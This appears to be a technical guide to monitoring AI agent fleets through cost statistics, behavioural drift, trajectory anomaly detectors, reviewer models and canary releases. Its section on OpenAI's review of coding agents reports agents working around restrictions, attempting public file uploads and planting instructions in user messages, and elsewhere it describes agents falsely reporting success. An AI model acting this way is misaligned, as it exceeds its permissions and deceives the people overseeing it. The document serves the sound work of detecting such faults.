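Code repair handles 25 runs an hour if the work arrives evenly. The logarithm of cost per run has a standard deviation of 0.8, so its hourly average has a standard error of 0.8/√25 = 0.16. One standard error is a 17% rise in typical cost, since e^0.16 is 1.17. The upper warning threshold, at two standard errors, is 38% above the baseline, and the upper critical threshold, at three, is 62% above. By chance alone, the hourly figure exceeds the warning threshold about once every two days and the critical threshold about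 once a month.

If a fault raises typical cost by 17%, the hourly average centres one standard error above the baseline, but the critical alert fires only at three. About one hour in 44 reaches that threshold, so the average delay is about 44 hours. The rule is applied to each hour separately, so an hour that falls just short of the threshold doesn't make an alert in the next hour any more likely.

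The number of runs per hour also affects the band. With four runs in an hour at night, the standard error is 0.4 and the critical threshold is more than three times the baseline. The monitor should recalculate the standard error for each hour from the number of runs that finished in it, because otherwise most of its false alarms will come at night.

### Seasonal forecasts

A single baseline for all hours works reasonably well for cost per run but badly for total spending, because the number of runs rises every working morning and falls every evening. A seasonal forecast uses a separate expected value for each hour of the week, so the monitor compares Monday at 9:00 with earlier Mondays at 9:00. AWS CloudWatch learns these patterns automatically and draws a band of normal values around the forecast.

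However, each expected value is based on very little data. Four weeks include only four Mondays at 9:00, so if a fault doubled the cost on one of them, the expected value for that hour would be 19% too high. A public holiday on a Monday would look like a collapse in demand.

A team can avoid much of this trouble by splitting total spending into the number of runs and the cost per run. It needs the seasonal forecast only for the number of runs, and can use an ordinary baseline for the cost per run. Watching the number of runs also catches a dispatcher that submits every task twice, which doubles the bill while the cost per run stays normal.

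### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one hour to the next, which a band doesn't do. Its formula is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the gap between this hour's average log cost and the baseline, in standard errors. Each hour, the monitor adds z(t) minus a small allowance, k, to a running total, S, and resets S to zero if the result is negative. It raises an alert when S exceeds a threshold, h. In healthy hours z averages zero, so subtracting k tends to bring S back down. If a fault raises the average z above k, S tends to climb.

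Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. The next table gives a worked example covering 13 invented hours of code repair. The baseline cost is $1.50, and a fault raises typical cost by 17% from the start of hour 4.

| Hour | Typical cost | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.57 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | $1.32 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | $1.79 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 (fault begins) | $1.88 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | $1.55 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
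| 6 | $2.03 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 7 | $1.68 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | $1.43 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 9 | $2.10 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | $1.73 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| 11 | $1.85 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 12 | $1.65 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 13 | $1.82 | 1.2 | 5.6 (alert) |

The alert comes at the end of the tenth faulty hour. The critical band would not have triggered an alert, because no single hour reached three standard errors. In hour 8, the agents looked slightly cheaper than normal.

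The total also gives a rough estimate of when the fault began and how large it is. S was last at zero in hour 2, so the estimated onset is hour 3, one hour before the true onset. To estimate the size, the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* divides the value of S at the alert by the number of hours since S left zero, then adds k. The result is 5.6/11 + 0.5, or about 1.0 standard errors, which matches the true size of 17%.

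Ten hours is typical for a rise of this size. In statistics, the average run length is the average number of observations before an alert ("run" here doesn't mean an agent's run). The chapter gives this figure for several detectors, and the table below converts the figures into hours of code repair. The last column is for a moving average that gives 40% of the weight to the newest hour and progressively less to older ones.

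| Rise in typical cost | Standard errors | Band of 3 standard deviations | CUSUM | Weighted moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 370 hours | 465 hours | 370 hours |
| 8% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 17% | 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 38% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 62% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

JMP, a maker of statistics software, gets the same values for the CUSUM, 465.44 and 10.38. The CUSUM detects a 17% rise about four times as fast as the band and raises fewer false alarms. The band is slightly faster for a very large rise, so people often use both, according to the chapter. The weighted average is a reasonable compromise for a team that wants only one detector.

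The team has more reason to expect trouble after it repairs a fault or releases a new version. It can then start S at h/2 instead of zero, which cuts the average delay in detecting a 17% rise from 10.4 hours to 6.4 and shortens the average time to a false alarm only from 465 hours to 430.

Averaging logarithms plays down faults that affect only a few runs. If one code-repair run in 50 starts costing ten times as much, the bill rises by 18%, but the average log cost rises by less than a third of a standard error, which the CUSUM would need several days to detect. A count of the runs that cost more than the baseline's 99th percentile works much better, since it would rise from about 6 a day to 14, and the team should chart it alongside the average log cost.

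### Delay against false alarms

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM and the average run length in 1954 for inspecting factory output. He wrote that the average run length measures the expense of false alarms when output is good, and the delay, and so the amount of scrap made before anyone acts, when output is bad. For a fleet of agents, the equivalent of scrap is wasted spending and poor work. Lowering the threshold h shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

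Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, states that a CUSUM with k at half the size of the rise has the shortest average delay for that rise among CUSUMs with the same false-alarm rate. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as the permitted false-alarm rate becomes very low, no detector of any kind has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. Both results require the team to choose the size of rise in advance. A k of 0.5 is right for a rise of one standard error, and the table above shows that the delay for half that rise is nearly four times as long.

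Lorden's theory also shows that detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. In a standard approximation with k = 0.5 and b = h + 1.17, a CUSUM that watches only for rises runs for an average of about 2(e^b − b − 1) hours before a false alarm, and takes an average of about 2(b − 1) hours to detect a rise of one standard error. Raising h by 1 therefore adds two hours of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times as rare.

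This also allows a fairer comparison with a simple daily check. A full day has 600 code repairs, which shrinks the standard error from 0.16 to about 0.033, so a 17% rise that lasts all day is nearly five standard errors. A three-sigma check for rises, run once a day, would detect it after about 27 hours on average, counting the part of the first day before the fault began, and would raise a false alarm about once every two years. A CUSUM with h = 8 has about the same false alarm rate and takes 16 hours. The CUSUM is still the better detector, but a team with no time to build one loses less than you would expect from the figures of 10 and 44 hours.

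All these calculations assume that the hours are independent and that the baseline is exactly right. Similar tasks tend to arrive together, which can keep the hourly averages high or low for several hours in a row and cause many more false alarms. Before choosing h, the team should measure the spread of the hourly averages directly, run the CUSUM over a few months of healthy records, and count the alerts.

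False alarms come at irregular intervals even when the threshold is well chosen. For a CUSUM that averages 370 observations before a false alarm, SigmaXL, another statistics package, gives a median of 255. Half of the false alarms therefore come within 255 observations, so one in the first week isn't a reason to loosen the threshold.

### False alarms across the fleet

The false-alarm time of 465 hours applies to a CUSUM that watches for both rises and falls and raises an alert for either. One that watches a single stream of data only for rises will raise false alarms about half as often, or about once every 930 hours (39 days), which few people would mind.

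A fleet has many streams, however. An organisation that tracks five measures for each of 60 task types has 300. If each stream raises a false alarm every 930 hours, the fleet produces nearly eight a day, or about 54 a week. If real faults occur once a week, 54 alerts out of 55 are false. People soon stop reading such alerts carefully, and they respond more and more slowly, until the delay outweighs anything the detector saved.

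The most direct remedy is a stricter threshold. The approximation above gives these results for rises in cost:

| Threshold h | False alarms from one stream | False alarms from 300 streams | Average delay for a rise of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every 14 days | 21 a day | 8 hours |
| 5 | Every 39 days | 8 a day | 10 hours |
| 7 | Every 10 months | 1 a day | 14 hours |
| 9 | Every 6 years | 1 a week | 18 hours |

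Raising h from 5 to 9 removes about 98% of the false alarms and adds eight hours to the delay. For code repair, a 17% rise wastes about $9 an hour, so the extra eight hours cost roughly $70. That seems worthwhile for any team with too few people to read alerts. For a task type that costs a hundred times as much, the team might keep h at 5 and accept the extra alerts.

One way to group alerts is to combine those that have something in common. If a provider's cache fails, for example, 40 streams may raise alerts within an hour, and the monitor can combine them into one message because they share a provider. This causes no delay as long as the monitor sends the first alert immediately and adds the others to it. But it removes few of the eight false alarms a day, since those occur independently and seldom have anything in common.

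The alternative is to pool the streams, for example by merging every five similar task types into one. That leaves 60 streams and cuts false alarms to about 1.5 a day, but healthy runs from four task types then dilute a fault in the fifth. If the five are of equal size and spread, a rise of one standard error in one of them is only 0.45 standard errors in the pooled average, and the average detection delay grows from about 10 hours to 48. Pooling is much worse than raising the threshold if faults usually affect one task type at a time, and it also reintroduces the problem of a changing mix of work. Pooling makes more sense for faults that affect every type together, such as a price change or a bad update to the shared harness.

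Ranking alerts by money at risk changes the order in which people investigate them without changing the detectors. The monitor multiplies the estimated percentage rise in spend by the task type's normal spend. A 17% rise is worth about $14 an hour for open research and $2 an hour for invoice matching, so the research alert goes first. If the team can investigate three alerts a day, the cheapest ones may wait several days, but the expensive ones are not delayed further. However, this ranking counts only the cost of running the agents. The Mandiant agent also disrupted business transactions, and an invoice agent that spends an extra $2 an hour may be paying the wrong suppliers. A sensible ranking therefore gives more weight to agents that can move money or change records.

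The alert also has to reach the right person. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the simulation, notes in a blog post reported by SC Media that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. AWS recommends sending alerts that trace to a particular agent to the team that develops it, and alerts about shared infrastructure to the operations team. It also suggests preparing instructions for each type of alert. The likely remedy is a change of prompt if the increase comes from planning tokens, a cache for the tool's results if it comes from tool calls, and a stricter policy on what the agent remembers if it comes from stored memory.

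### When spending falls

A fall in cost can mean that agents have stopped doing their work. An agent whose login has expired may give up after the first step and report that it has finished. ZenML lists false reports of success among the common faults of multi-agent systems, and notes that they go unnoticed when nobody checks the results.

Suppose 15% of code-repair runs start ending after a single five-cent step. The daily bill drops by about $180, which looks like good news. But the average log cost falls by 0.51, more than three standard errors, so either a band or a CUSUM would normally raise an alert within a few hours. The CUSUM for falls is the same formula with the sign of z reversed:

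S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) − z(t) − k)

Watching for falls in spend as well as rises doubles the number of false alarms, from nearly 8 a day to about 15 for 300 streams at h = 5. Raising the threshold slightly for both directions offsets this but delays detection by an hour or two. A list sorted by wasted money would put falls last, so it is better to rank them by the value of the work the agents may have left undone, even if that value is a rough guess.

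The first check on a fall in recorded spend is to compare the total with the provider's usage report, which will quickly expose a recording error such as a renamed token field. The second is to look at the success rate. If tasks still succeed as often as before, the agents may have become more efficient.

A lower bill may also result from a deliberate decision that turns out badly. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the default effort setting in Claude Code, which controls how long the model thinks, mainly because long thinking had made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

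## Detecting unusual behaviour

Spending data could have shown that Claude Code was thinking less after March 2026, but not that its answers had become worse. To detect worse answers, a monitor has to look at what the agents do. Behaviour is harder to compare than cost because a run has a single cost but may have dozens of tool calls, and their order, inputs and results can all matter. A monitor can look for unusual behaviour across many runs, within one trajectory, and in the interactions between agents.

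### Many runs at once

The simplest behavioural measures are how often agents use each tool, how many steps a run takes, and what share of runs agents pass to a person. Each task type needs its own baseline for these measures, as it does for cost. Steps per run are usually skewed like cost, so taking logarithms and applying CUSUM works for them too.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a rising escalation rate an early warning that agents are becoming less capable. A fall, as in the invoice example, deserves as much attention. If invoice agents normally escalate 5% of runs, the chance of 135 runs in a row without an escalation is about one in a thousand (0.95^135). At 1,200 runs a day, 135 runs take less than three hours. At 110 runs a day, they take about 30 hours, which is roughly the delay in the invented timetable for the invoice fault.

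AWS also suggests scoring agents' work automatically for qualities such as correctness and choice of tools, and setting alarms on the scores. A sudden drop in quality may show up in these scores before the other measures change.

The mix of tools needs a measure that combines several shares into one number. A common choice is the total variation distance between two distributions:

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

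Here pᵢ is tool i's share of calls in the baseline, and qᵢ is its share in the period under test. The distance is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tool in common. The factor of ½ is there because every point one tool gains is a point that another loses. In this invented example, an update has changed how invoice agents work:

| Tool | Baseline share | Share after the update | Difference |
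|---|---|---|---|
| Read document | 30% | 34% | +4 |
| Search orders | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| Check supplier record | 20% | 8% | −12 |
| Record decision | 15% | 18% | +3 |
| Message a clerk | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, 0.12. This means 12% of the calls would have to move to other tools to restore the old mix.

The shares exaggerate how much has changed. Each run records one decision, so the average run has gone from 6.7 calls (1/0.15) to 5.6 (1/0.18). Supplier checks have fallen from 1.3 per run to 0.4, while calls to every other tool have hardly changed. The other tools' shares rose mainly because shares add up to 100%. An engineer who gets an alert about the mix should look at calls per run next.

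No rule would have fired in this example, since the agents are allowed to use all five tools. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves more generally that if two stretches of behaviour contain no forbidden actions, any blend of them contains none either, so an agent can drift from one to the other without breaking a rule.

Healthy agents also produce distances above zero. *AgentMark* (2026) repeated the same tasks and compared the agents' choices using Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The average was 0.07 to 0.08 for the first step of a run. Over whole runs it rose to 0.18 on one set of tasks and 0.46 on another, because early differences lead to later ones.

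Sample size matters too. If calls were independent, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.075 in a sample of 100 calls and 0.008 in a full day's 8,000, given the baseline mix in the table. A distance of 0.12 could therefore be chance in a sample of 100, but over a full day it is clearly a real change.

A team can set the threshold from its own records. It draws many random samples of runs from the baseline period, each the same size as the samples it will test, and calculates each sample's distance from the baseline. The distance that only 1% of the samples exceed is a reasonable threshold. The samples should consist of whole runs because calls within a run depend on one another.

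*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows in a simulation why the samples should match. With a matched threshold, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten healthy ones. It also flagged three healthy agents when the threshold came from splitting the baseline in half.

Small groups need extra care because an outlier inflates the standard deviation of its own group. In a group of ten, no member can be more than three standard deviations from a mean that includes it, so a threshold of three would never trigger an alert. When comparing runs, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the run under test out of the mean and standard deviation.

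Some monitors combine many measures into a single score. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index of 12 measures, three of which cover tool use and have a combined weight of 0.25. If those three have equal weight, halving one of them lowers the index by only about 0.04. A single score is convenient for a dashboard, but alerts should be based on the separate measures.

### One trajectory at a time

When an agent fails in a single run, for example by deleting the wrong files, the run's record often contains evidence of the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents, using AI tools to help label them. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure. The fault was detected in only a third of the runs, and in none of them did detection lead to a response that removed the error.

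A monitor can compare trajectories by edit distance, the fewest steps it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence of calls into another. Suppose a normal invoice run reads the document, searches the orders, checks the supplier and records a decision. A run that skips the supplier check is at distance 1, and so is a run that reads the document twice. The first might pay a fraudulent supplier, while the second wastes a few cents. They get the same distance because edit distance counts every change equally, whatever the step is for.

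Agents also take different sequences of actions to do the same task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents answering questions produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences per ten runs. A monitor that flagged every new sequence would raise many false alarms, especially on long tasks. But the same study found that inconsistency predicts failure, so the amount of variation is worth charting.

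### Contacts between agents

Every trajectory can look reasonable even when there is a fault. For example, a planning agent might ask a research agent to clarify its answer, and the research agent might reply by asking what the planner meant. Each message is polite and relevant, but the two agents can exchange hundreds of them without finishing anything. The two GetOnStack agents behind the $47,000 bill apparently did this.

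AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking message rates, response times, errors for each pair of agents, how often each workflow runs, and changes in which agents contact which. Tracking who contacts whom can reveal unusual behaviour that is hard to see in message totals. For example, a fleet might normally send 3,000 messages a day, none of them from code-repair agents to the agents that handle payments. If the code-repair agents then send 30 extra messages to the payment agents, the total rises by only 1%, but even the first message is unusual for that pair.

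A fleet with 60 task types has 3,540 possible sender-and-receiver pairs, and a detector for each would produce far too many false alarms. Most pairs never communicate, so the team can list the expected contacts and raise an alert for any new one. It then needs statistical detectors only for the pairs that exchange messages regularly.

A change that looks trivial to one team can matter to another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary customer-service fleet of 45 agents, with three teams that each monitor their own part. General support agents normally resolve 85% of enquiries, pass 12% to technical specialists and pass 3% to account managers. One week the figures are 84%, 13% and 3%. The total variation distance is 0.01, and the support team's monitor does not flag the change. But if the number of enquiries is unchanged, the specialists are receiving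 8% more from general support.

Counting errors misses some communication failures between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou (2026) introduced faults such as lost and delayed messages into groups of coding agents. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal. That share was 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing, presumably because the receiving agent carried on with what it had. A simple check that each message contains the required fields would probably catch many of these failures.

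Zhou also found that agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks under such faults, compared with about 3% for agents in a chain or a hierarchy. A team with limited time should check the messages in its chains first.

Faults between agents are also harder to diagnose than to notice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* that different problems in passing, using or checking information can cause similar symptoms. They found a strong statistical association between the pattern of communication and the type of failure, so an alert should show which agents exchanged messages.

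More elaborate detectors analyse that map directly as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as links. One comparison method in *SAIGuard* (2026) flags agents that differ from their neighbours. This makes sense when neighbouring agents do similar work, but in a fleet of specialists a healthy agent may differ from all its neighbours.

### Detectors that learn from trajectories

Researchers have built detectors that learn to tell good agent runs from bad ones, and usually report three figures for them. Recall is the share of bad runs that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

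*TraceAegis* starts from records of normal tool calls. It works out which tools usually come before which, splits each path into short units, and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a clinic, for example, knee or arm pain might lead to a referral to orthopaedics. A new run passes if its calls come in a known order and meet these conditions. Checking the conditions can catch an agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even when its calls come in a normal order.

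The researchers tested this on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. They generated the abnormal traces by giving agents improper tasks, falsifying tool responses or slightly altering normal tasks. The best F1 scores were 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent, but the scores depend heavily on the language model used. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, they were 0.814 and 0.739.

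*TraceAegis* also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences in an exercise at a technology company, where testers attacked a production system. This suggests good recall outside the laboratory, although the testers had planted these anomalies too, and the figure does not measure how many normal runs *TraceAegis* would flag.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on good and bad trajectories. To make the bad ones, the researchers took expert trajectories from fields such as coding and web browsing, changed a step in each, and had another model continue from there. The bad trajectories fall into three groups: the agent fails the task, wastes steps, or carries on when the task is impossible or already finished. The dataset has 63,484 trajectories, exactly half of them bad, and all the bad ones are synthetic.

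TrajAD achieved an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over the good and bad classes, on trajectories held out of training. It also identified the faulty step 53.8% of the time, while general-purpose models of similar size managed less than 10%. A person reviewing a long run can then start at the suspect step, and the agent may be able to go back to that point instead of starting again. On a field missing from TrajAD's training data, its F1 did not fall much, but it found the faulty step only 38% of the time.

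*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) describes a much faster detector, a small neural network trained on 5,752 good trajectories. The network learns which sequences of steps suit which tasks, and how to compress and reconstruct a normal sequence. A run looks anomalous if its steps don't suit the task or if the network reconstructs them badly. Each check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the language models in the same test took between 557 and 892 milliseconds. A harness could therefore run a check before every step.

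In the main test, GPT-5 inserted between one and three wrong steps into good trajectories, such as closing a music app in the middle of a search for music. On sets with roughly equal numbers of good and bad trajectories, the F1 was 0.88 for one source and 0.94 for the other.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of bad runs and reported recall of 86% and 92%. But neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detector's F1 also fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, and many agents in a real fleet take far more than 11 steps.

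*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) investigated which parts of the record a detector needs. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which staged attacks from a research benchmark altered the inputs or outputs of tools. The study's main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where chance is 0.5.

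A detector using only metadata, such as tool names and the length of responses, had an AUROC of 0.64. Using the text of the calls and responses instead raised it to 0.917, and a simpler standard method, an ensemble of decision trees, reached 0.975 on the same text. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of model. A team that keeps only token counts and timings, which are enough for monitoring cost, therefore has to run a text-based detector before it deletes the text.

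### How tests can flatter a detector

Researchers often divide their records into training and test sets at random, so the same tasks appear in both. A detector can then score well by learning which tasks tend to appear among the attacks. When Zavrak put entirely different tasks in the two sets, the AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.640 for metadata and from 0.992 to 0.891 for text. A team testing a detector on its own records should separate the tasks in the same way.

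Synthetic faults can also leave marks that real faults wouldn't. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted faults in real runs by altering the recorded links between steps. A check for one side effect of the alteration identified every planted fault, though it used no information about how agents fail, so they did not treat results on that data as evidence about detectors. *TrajAD*, *Trajectory Guard* and *TraceAegis* make their anomalies in other ways and may not have this flaw, but the risk is a reason to trust their scores less than scores on natural failures.

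Zhao and colleagues found that detectors did worse on natural failures. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.850 on coding runs but only 0.665 on runs from a customer-service benchmark. Detectors that scored the runs at several points as they progressed did almost as well, with averages of up to 0.818 and 0.645, so waiting for a run to finish may not improve detection much.

Run size may explain some of the coding result. Adding information on how the steps depend on one another improved the AUROC by 0.147 over a simple model of run size, but made no difference over a more flexible one. Before adopting an elaborate detector, a team should check that it outperforms a well-fitted model of run size.

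### One bad run in 2,000

The test sets for *TrajAD*, *Trajectory Guard* and *TraceAegis* contain roughly as many bad runs as good ones. Bad runs are usually rarer in a working fleet, so a larger share of the same detector's alerts would be false alarms.

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and flags 2% of good runs. In a test with 1,000 good and 1,000 bad runs, it raises 900 true alerts and 20 false ones, so its precision is 98% and its F1 is 0.94. Now suppose the invented fleet makes 2,000 runs a day and one of them is bad. The detector flags about 40 of the 1,999 good runs each day, and it flags the bad run on nine days in ten. Its precision is then 0.9/(0.9 + 40), or about 2%, and its F1 is 0.04.

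In general, if b is the share of runs that are bad:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b))

The next table applies this formula to published results. The false-positive rates for *TraceAegis* and *Trajectory Guard* are estimates from their precision and recall. A real fleet's normal runs would differ from those in the tests, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
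|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 40 | 2.2% |
| *TraceAegis*, clinic, best model | 96% | 3.3% | 67 | 1.4% |
| Advani, synthetic anomalies | 91% | 4.9% | 97 | 0.9% |
| Zavrak, boosted trees | 93% | 7.1% | 142 | 0.6% |
| Zavrak, random forest | 97% | 19.1% | 382 | 0.3% |

For half the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the detector could flag at most about one good run in 2,200. Raising the threshold may not bring false alarms down to that rate. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of attacks on agents, produced 14 false alarms in its test and gave 12 of them a probability of attack above 99%. They came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as installing security patches, cleaning up files and opening outside websites. A threshold high enough to remove those alarms would also remove most true alerts.

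A detector this imprecise can be poor at finding a single bad run but still quite good at finding a fault that affects 1% of runs, if the team charts the number of runs it flags each day. Suppose a faulty update affects 20 of the 2,000 runs. The expected number of flags rises from 40 to about 58, which is nearly three standard deviations above normal if the runs are independent. A CUSUM on the daily count would detect that increase within a day or two.

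### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The usual way to detect a single bad run is to re-examine flagged runs with a better method. This is often a reviewer model, a language model that reads an agent's trajectory and judges whether something is wrong.

In the example, the first detector passes about 41 of the 2,000 runs to the reviewer. If the reviewer also has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs it reads, two false alarms a day remain. The chance of catching the bad run falls to 81%, since both stages have to flag it, but the share of alerts that are real rises from 2% to 29%. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a review, reviewing only the flagged runs costs about $20 a day, compared with $1,000 for reviewing every run.

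That calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because the reviewer sees only runs that already look odd. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models reading security logs flagged much harmless activity, apparently because they reacted strongly to unusual names and high volumes. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the runs it received, 12 false alarms a day would remain and only 6% of alerts would be real. The team should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate on flagged runs, not on a random sample.

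Google Cloud's monitoring service has three layers of this kind:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning detectors scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A reasoning-based analysis examines each flagged session, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including their inputs and the state of the run.

Google's overview gives no accuracy figures, so customers have to measure false alarms and misses themselves. The service works only for agents built with Google's own development kit and running on its platform, and it requires logs that include the text of prompts and responses. Zavrak's results suggest that requiring this text is sensible, though it means storing more sensitive data.

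The layers also need rules for handling confirmed anomalies. Boston and colleagues assign each finding a severity level and send only the two most serious levels to people. In their test of an early-stage auditing system on 220 synthetic runs, 243 findings went to people and 10,210 went to automatic tracking.

This cut the reading by a factor of 43, but it didn't show that the monitors had found the right things. Runs with errors that the researchers had planted in the documents looked the same as clean runs, because defects in the system itself obscured the planted errors. A team whose agents are still poorly connected to its other software should fix those connections before expecting a monitor to notice subtle mistakes.

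### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a more expensive approach. It used its most powerful models to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, by its own figures, without a cheap first stage to select runs. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The main reviewer at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was given everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. This describes only the earlier system, because OpenAI changed its monitoring after an incident in July 2026.

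The reviewers found agents that worked around restrictions to complete a task, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to plant instructions in their messages to users. In one case, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with commands of its own. OpenAI attributed these behaviours mostly to agents being too eager to finish the user's task, and reported no real examples of sabotage or scheming.

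The system also flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what the system missed. Employees tend to report what they notice, and a reviewer that reads whole trajectories should notice at least as much, so the comparison would not reveal faults too subtle for either to notice. OpenAI's monitoring staff treated deliberate tests of the reviewers as a high priority. Only such tests can measure recall, because the testers know how many faults there are to find.

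The 0.1% outside the system may also matter more than its size suggests. A monitor's developers have the least experience with unusual set-ups, and faults may be more common in them. A fleet's owner should list the runs that monitoring doesn't cover and give them stricter hard limits.

### What reviewers and statistics miss

A reviewer model may share the weaknesses of the agent it reviews, especially if both come from the same company. If the agent misreads an instruction, the reviewer may misread it in the same way and approve the result. OpenAI reduced this risk by reviewing each trajectory several times with different monitors, some of them older models. But models with similar training may still make similar mistakes. Zhao and colleagues warn that even agreement between models from different companies can reflect preferences the models share.

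A team can measure how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the same runs with known faults. Suppose each reviews 200 runs and misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, they would have about two misses in common. If they have 15 in common, the second reviewer adds very little, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of check.

Some harmful runs look almost exactly like good ones. Zavrak's neural-network detector caught 87% of sessions in which an attacker had changed both the inputs and the outputs of tools, but only 37% of those with altered inputs alone. A harmful call may differ from a safe one only in a file name or account number. If an invoice agent pays the right amount to the wrong account, the number of steps, the tools and the cost are all normal. The most reliable check in such a case compares the account number with a supplier list that the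 agent can't edit.

Statistics have the opposite weakness. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that a distance between two distributions doesn't show whether the change is desirable. In the earlier example, supplier checks might have fallen because the agent became careless, or because an engineer moved the check into the harness, where it now runs automatically. The distance is 0.12 in both cases. Recording planned changes next to the charts helps whoever receives the alert see what the engineers changed that week.

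Each week's human review should include a random sample of runs that no detector flagged, but a small sample can rule out only common faults. If a reviewer reads 50 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of such runs are bad. If one unflagged run in 2,000 is bad, a reviewer reading 50 a week would take about 40 weeks, on average, to find the first.

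## Releasing new versions to one task type at a time

Detectors of spend and behaviour have to watch for faults that could begin at any time. Faults in a new version of an agent are easier to watch for because the team chooses when it starts work. New versions are also likely to cause faults. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, changes to software or its configuration trigger most of Google's incidents.

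A canary release gives the new version a small share of the real work for a limited time, while the old version, called the control, does the rest. The team compares the two and either widens the release or returns to the old version. Tests before release are still worth running, but *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded workload fully matches live work, which keeps changing.

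### What a canary gains

A fault in the new version can't begin before the canary's first run, so the team knows the earliest time it could have started. Running both versions at the same time also rules out many false explanations, because a month-end rush or a slow database affects both. Comparing this week with last week would mix those effects with the effect of the release, which is why Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky.

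The monitor has to record the two versions separately. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests. This raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point, which may look like noise. A chart split by version shows the fault clearly.

The canary also limits how much work a fault can spoil, but it may not reduce the damage done before the fault is detected. For example, when the invoice agent stops passing doubtful invoices to a clerk, the fault becomes clear after about 135 runs without an escalation. In the invented fleet, all the invoice agents together complete that many runs in under three hours, while a 5% canary takes 54 hours. In both cases, the faulty version has approved about seven doubtful invoices by then.

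The benefit of the canary comes after the alert. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads it for 60 hours, a fully released version approves another 150 doubtful invoices, while the canary approves seven or eight.

Google's chapter assumes for simplicity that detection takes about as long with a canary as without one. That is reasonable for a busy website, but a fleet's canary may complete only one or two runs an hour. A canary is therefore likely to increase the hours needed to detect a problem, while greatly reducing the harm done in each hour.

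Evidence that canary releases prevent incidents comes mainly from ordinary software. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze, the navigation company, estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The dispatcher should assign tasks to the two versions at random within each task type. If people choose easy tasks for the new version, it will look better than it is. Google also recommends keeping each piece of work in the same group from start to finish. For agents, that includes helper agents and retries. If the old version retries tasks that the new version has failed, the final success rate will not show those failures.

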